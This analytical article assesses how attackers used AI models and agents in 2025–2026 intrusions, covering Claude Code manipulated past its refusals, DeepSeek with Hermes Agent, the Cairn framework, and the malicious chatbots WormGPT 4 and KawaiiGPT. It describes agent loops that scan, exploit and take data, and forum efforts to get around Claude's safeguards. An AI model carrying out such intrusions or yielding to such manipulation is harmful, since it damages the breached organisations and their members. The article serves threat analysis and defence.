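The files that never reached a customer fell into three groups. The largest was demonstrations, some of which demanded a ransom payable to a bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. The other two were samples that organisations had used to test their own defences and conventional malware with an AI brand on it. Nobody meant the demonstrations and tests to reach a victim, so they lower the percentage without showing that AI-written attacks fail. Unit 42 doesn't give the size of each group, so readers can't recalculate the percentage with the demonstrations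 and tests left out.

Counting files is also different from counting attacks. Recipe Lister is a single file, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts.

### What the study could not measure

The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025. Unit 42 says KawaiiGPT was first seen in July 2025 and the WormGPT 4 sales campaigns began in late September. The study therefore can't measure the use of either tool, although it came out more than a year later. Its conclusion that malware authors have "not to date succeeded" in using AI to get past defences applies only to the first half of 2025.

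The records also cover only one company's customers. Organisations that pay for this kind of protection are probably harder to attack than the average small business, and the study has no data on people at home. It leaves out fraudulent emails without malware, which are probably the easiest thing to produce with a malicious LLM.

The perfect detection rate for the company's products also needs caution, because the researchers could only include files that somebody had already found and connected with AI. Malware that had escaped notice could not lower the rate.

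Malware built with AI can also show no obvious sign of it in the finished code. In January 2026 Check Point Research exposed VoidLink, a collection of malware for Linux servers with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. The researchers at first thought a coordinated team had made it. But the developer had carelessly left development files accessible, and these showed that one person had built it with TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The first working version took about a week, and the code ran to more than 88,000 lines. If the developer had been more careful, VoidLink would probably have looked like malware written by people, and it would have been left out of a study like Unit 42's.

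Check Point says the same work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. That estimate may come from the schedule the AI tool drew up for the project, and if so, it doesn't reliably show how long people would have needed. But the finished product is much more substantial than the short scripts Unit 42 got from WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, and its maker used an ordinary commercial tool.

### Claude and the 30 organisations

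In September 2025, the month WormGPT 4 went on sale, attackers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* reports nearly 30 targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The attackers, whom CYFIRMA describes as aligned with China, got into some of them.

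HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports Anthropic's estimate that its AI, Claude, performed 80 to 90 percent of the operations. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected credentials, moved through networks and copied out data. At the peak, it often made several requests a second. People stepped in for four to six critical decisions per target, which would be at most 180 decisions across 30 targets.

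The percentage shows that the attackers delegated most of the hands-on work, but it doesn't measure how much of the skill they delegated. Choosing a target or deciding whether to go further counts as very little activity, while a program can perform thousands of operations on routine checks. The identification of the model is unusually reliable because Anthropic runs Claude and receives the requests.

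Claude normally refuses to help with intrusions, and the attackers had to manipulate it. They still went straight to the mainstream product.

### DeepSeek with Hermes Agent

Unit 42's report of 30 July 2026 describes a much less successful attacker, a Chinese-speaking operator who used the name "knaithe". The operator sent instructions over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model, in this case DeepSeek, decide what to do and run commands on a computer. Unit 42 could study the operation closely because the agent, acting on a Telegram command, put the attacker's entire home directory on the open internet, including the agent's session logs.

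In one log from May, the agent, working by itself, first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. One was running a vulnerable version, but its settings prevented the attack. The agent then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a popular automation program with more than 25,000 installations exposed to the internet in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Those attacks also failed, at least in the part of the log that was recovered.

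The attacker had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a program for working with Python code. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets in total, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many of these attempts the agent made. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* counts the three organisations as victims but not the 11 servers.

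Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes" is hard to believe, because the search ended with checking about 40 servers. The attacker already used ordinary scanning scripts for the manual campaigns, and a script could have done much of the agent's work. The agent added the ability to give up on one product and choose another without instructions.

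The report also argues that the agent narrowly failed, since servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is partly fair, but finding such servers is a large part of an attacker's job.

The attacker's choice of model is more informative than the results. The attacker had also set up four other Chinese models and tried two Western tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The surviving records show little beyond connection tests for Claude Code, and signs of work but no chat logs for Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected with the campaign.

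Unit 42 thinks the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because the Western companies' controls made it the most permissive option. Cost or language could also explain the choice. The attacker used DeepSeek through its developer's own API, so didn't need a middleman such as WormGPT 4's seller.

In October, Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described another criminal who used DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, this time to steal credentials, plan telephone fraud and copy databases. The same month, Porat and Fakterman's *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (2026) reported on spies who combined AI with custom malware.

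### Ten organisations breached with Cairn

Open-weight models were involved in much more serious breaches in August and September 2026. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing framework. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the campaign included 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access to, or took data from, ten of them.

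Cairn runs a model in a loop. The model reviews what it has learned about the target, then chooses and carries out one action, and the framework records the result for the next round. The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Zhipu GLM ran 13 of them and two versions of DeepSeek ran 12, and neither model refused to take part.

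The attackers obtained dozens of working credentials at a standards body and overwrote a document for a live ballot there. Cairn logged access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. The attackers also created administrator accounts on a semiconductor company's production system. A weakness connected with a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government addresses.

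According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), Unit 42 did not establish that the attackers copied every record they could reach. It also couldn't match each operation to a target, so ten breaches out of 19 organisations is not a success rate for the 25 operations.

People chose the targets and goals, and could step in while an operation was running. They often typed little more than a website's domain and a one-line goal, but one task began with details of the target's remote-access system, including shared passwords, which somebody must have gathered beforehand. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran the whole campaign. It assessed with moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China, but found no confirmation that the Chinese government was involved.

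The weaknesses were familiar, such as poor passwords, faulty login checks and old software flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets without making the attacks more complex. Andy Piazza similarly told Jones (2026, *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*) that such tools let attackers "hit more targets faster".

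The May session using DeepSeek produced no breaches, but a campaign that used it a few months later produced ten. Newer models may explain some of the difference. The attackers in the later campaign also had a customised version of Cairn, their own research and different targets, so the two cases can't show how much the models had improved.

### Intrusions that people started and agents continued

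In a ransomware case that Cruz and colleagues described in September, the attacker went from first access to control of important systems in less than ten hours. Agents mapped the company's network, searched its code for passwords and used them to obtain administrator credentials and cloud keys. They also tried to plant backdoors in its infrastructure code, but the company's rules for approving changes stopped them. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses.

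Cruz and colleagues estimate that people would have needed around two weeks for the same work. The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. During ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier models. The attacker had reason to exaggerate to get paid, but the investigators also observed calls to several frontier AI agents in parallel. They don't name the models.

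Dekel and Fakterman studied more than ten campaigns from July to September 2026. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each began when attackers exploited a vulnerable web application and installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to a server. They then handed the intrusion to an AI agent. The targets included organizations in government, logistics, manufacturing and education.

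The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over, so the agent was about 17 times faster by this measure. In one intrusion, it ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. An agent that issues commands faster may not reach its goal proportionally faster, because it may try many things that don't work. One agent tried five ways of gaining higher permissions after earlier attempts had failed, though a person would have needed far longer to try them all.

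The agents were also fairly easy to recognise because they put headings in their commands and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained notes explaining the reasoning behind each step.

| Case | Model | Targets | Confirmed breaches | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that Anthropic disclosed, 2025 | Claude | Nearly 30 organisations | Some of them | Made four to six critical decisions per target |
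| "knaithe", 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 460, by agent and by hand | None by the agent; by hand, data from three organisations and commands on 11 servers | Set the agent's task and carried out the successful attacks |
| Ransomware case, 2026 | Unnamed frontier models | One company | One | Set objectives and made the important decisions |
| Cairn campaign, 2026 | Zhipu GLM and DeepSeek | At least 19 organisations | Ten | Chose targets and goals, supplied some research |
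| Web shell campaigns, 2026 | Not named | More than ten campaigns | At least one server in each | Broke in first, then set objectives |

### No named victim of WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT or FraudGPT

None of these accounts connects a victim with WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT or FraudGPT. Unit 42 investigated most of the cases and had already tested two of the three tools, so it had good reason to report any connection.

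Some attackers may still have used the tools successfully. Investigators could identify models in these cases largely because the attackers left logs behind or an AI company saw the requests. A fraudulent email doesn't record which model wrote it, so a customer who pastes a Telegram bot's message into an email leaves almost nothing for an investigator to find. If the bot is a wrapper, the AI company behind the underlying model may recognise the abuse without learning the name the bot was sold under.

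The table is also a poor sample of ordinary crime. Several of the attackers were probably spies or experienced hackers, while sellers of malicious LLMs aim largely at beginners. Small frauds rarely get this kind of investigation, even when they succeed.

The cases show that a serious attack doesn't require a chatbot sold as unrestricted. They also suggest that the tools Unit 42 tested have a practical disadvantage. WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT wrote text and scripts for a person to use, whereas the agents in these attacks ran commands, read the results and tried again. A seller could connect a malicious LLM to agent software, but attackers can already do this with DeepSeek at no extra charge.

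### What criminals said they preferred

Check Point Research followed underground forums in January and February 2026 and found users at every skill level trying to run uncensored models on their own computers. They wanted to avoid moderation, account bans and the attention of AI companies.

The results disappointed many of them. One seller of hacking tools said a local model was "more of a burden than something productive", and that commercial models were still useful despite tighter restrictions. Forum users estimated that a good private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train, and admitted that such models often made things up. At WormGPT 4's lifetime price of $220, a seller would need between 23 and 228 customers to recover that cost, not counting the cost of running the model.

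Check Point also cites a benchmark from RAPTOR, a legitimate security research project. In it, commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while local models' code was "often broken". This supports what the forum users said about local models, although code that compiles may still fail as an exploit, as Lin and colleagues found with the services of 2023.

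Check Point writes that "dark LLM" services had largely failed to deliver on their promises. It had seen people running local models offer to answer forbidden requests for others, but was unsure whether this would turn into lasting businesses.

Forum users who asked for ways around Claude's restrictions learned that easy public methods had disappeared, and that developing new ones was expensive because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts. This helps sellers, because someone who can't keep up with these changes might reasonably pay a seller to do it. But the service would have to be better than DeepSeek or GLM, neither of which refused the Cairn attackers.

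Forum posts don't always reflect what people do, and these are from early 2026. ReliaQuest observed a shift towards models such as Qwen, which conflicts with what the posts suggest. The Cairn campaign also shows that open-weight models had become good enough for real intrusions by summer 2026, although the attackers may have used copies hosted by a company instead of running their own.

In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, senior manager Richard Emerson describes criminals who steal access to companies' cloud AI services, and says recent trends suggest that some are moving on to training their own malicious models. Stolen computing power would remove the main obstacle that forum users complained about. Emerson gives no example of such a model, so his account is a reason to watch for custom malicious LLMs but doesn't show that anyone has built a good one.

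### Piazza's caution and Unit 42's warning

Piazza was more sceptical in the same article, which followed Unit 42's incident response report of February 2026. Piazza said that Unit 42 had not observed a meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities, and that the campaigns using AI were at an early stage, had not had major impacts and seemed more common in the media than they were. After the July investigation, Piazza told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks Unit 42 was seeing were "not very successful".

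Piazza's superiors sounded very different on 26 August, the day after the study of 405 samples came out. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports a briefing at which Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, spoke of "a generational shift in cybersecurity". The team warned that AI agents and frontier models had shifted the advantage from defenders to attackers.

Rubin's main example was an attacker who exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than ten hours, which Rubin thought would once have taken at least ten days. This is probably the ransomware case that Cruz and colleagues published a week later, although they describe more than 50 attack techniques, not 50 applications, and compare the attack to two weeks of work. Both the ten days and the two weeks are estimates of how long people would have needed, and a single successful attack can't show whether attackers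 or defenders have the advantage overall.

Rubin also relied on Unit 42's internal tests of frontier models, some not generally available. In April, Unit 42 predicted that attackers would have similar capabilities within a year, and by August Rubin saw "the early waves" of this threat. These tests are a good reason to prepare, but they only measure what attackers may soon be able to do.

The disagreement arises partly because the August study looked at malware files from 2025 and earlier, while the briefing was about agents in 2026. Piazza had also called the cautious assessment temporary, and warned that companies relying on detection and response could struggle if AI made attackers faster or let them operate on a larger scale. In the later Cairn campaign, one small group pursued 19 organisations within two weeks.

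Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, since it sells a service called Frontier AI Defense and promotes it in its reports on these attacks. Showing a general shift would require data on how often attackers succeeded across many organisations before and after they adopted agents. Unit 42 has published individual cases instead, and its advice after Cairn was to strengthen identity controls, expose fewer systems to the internet and install software patches. At the August briefing, Sherrod DeGrippo made a narrower claim than the headline warning, saying that attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, but still "piece by piece by piece".
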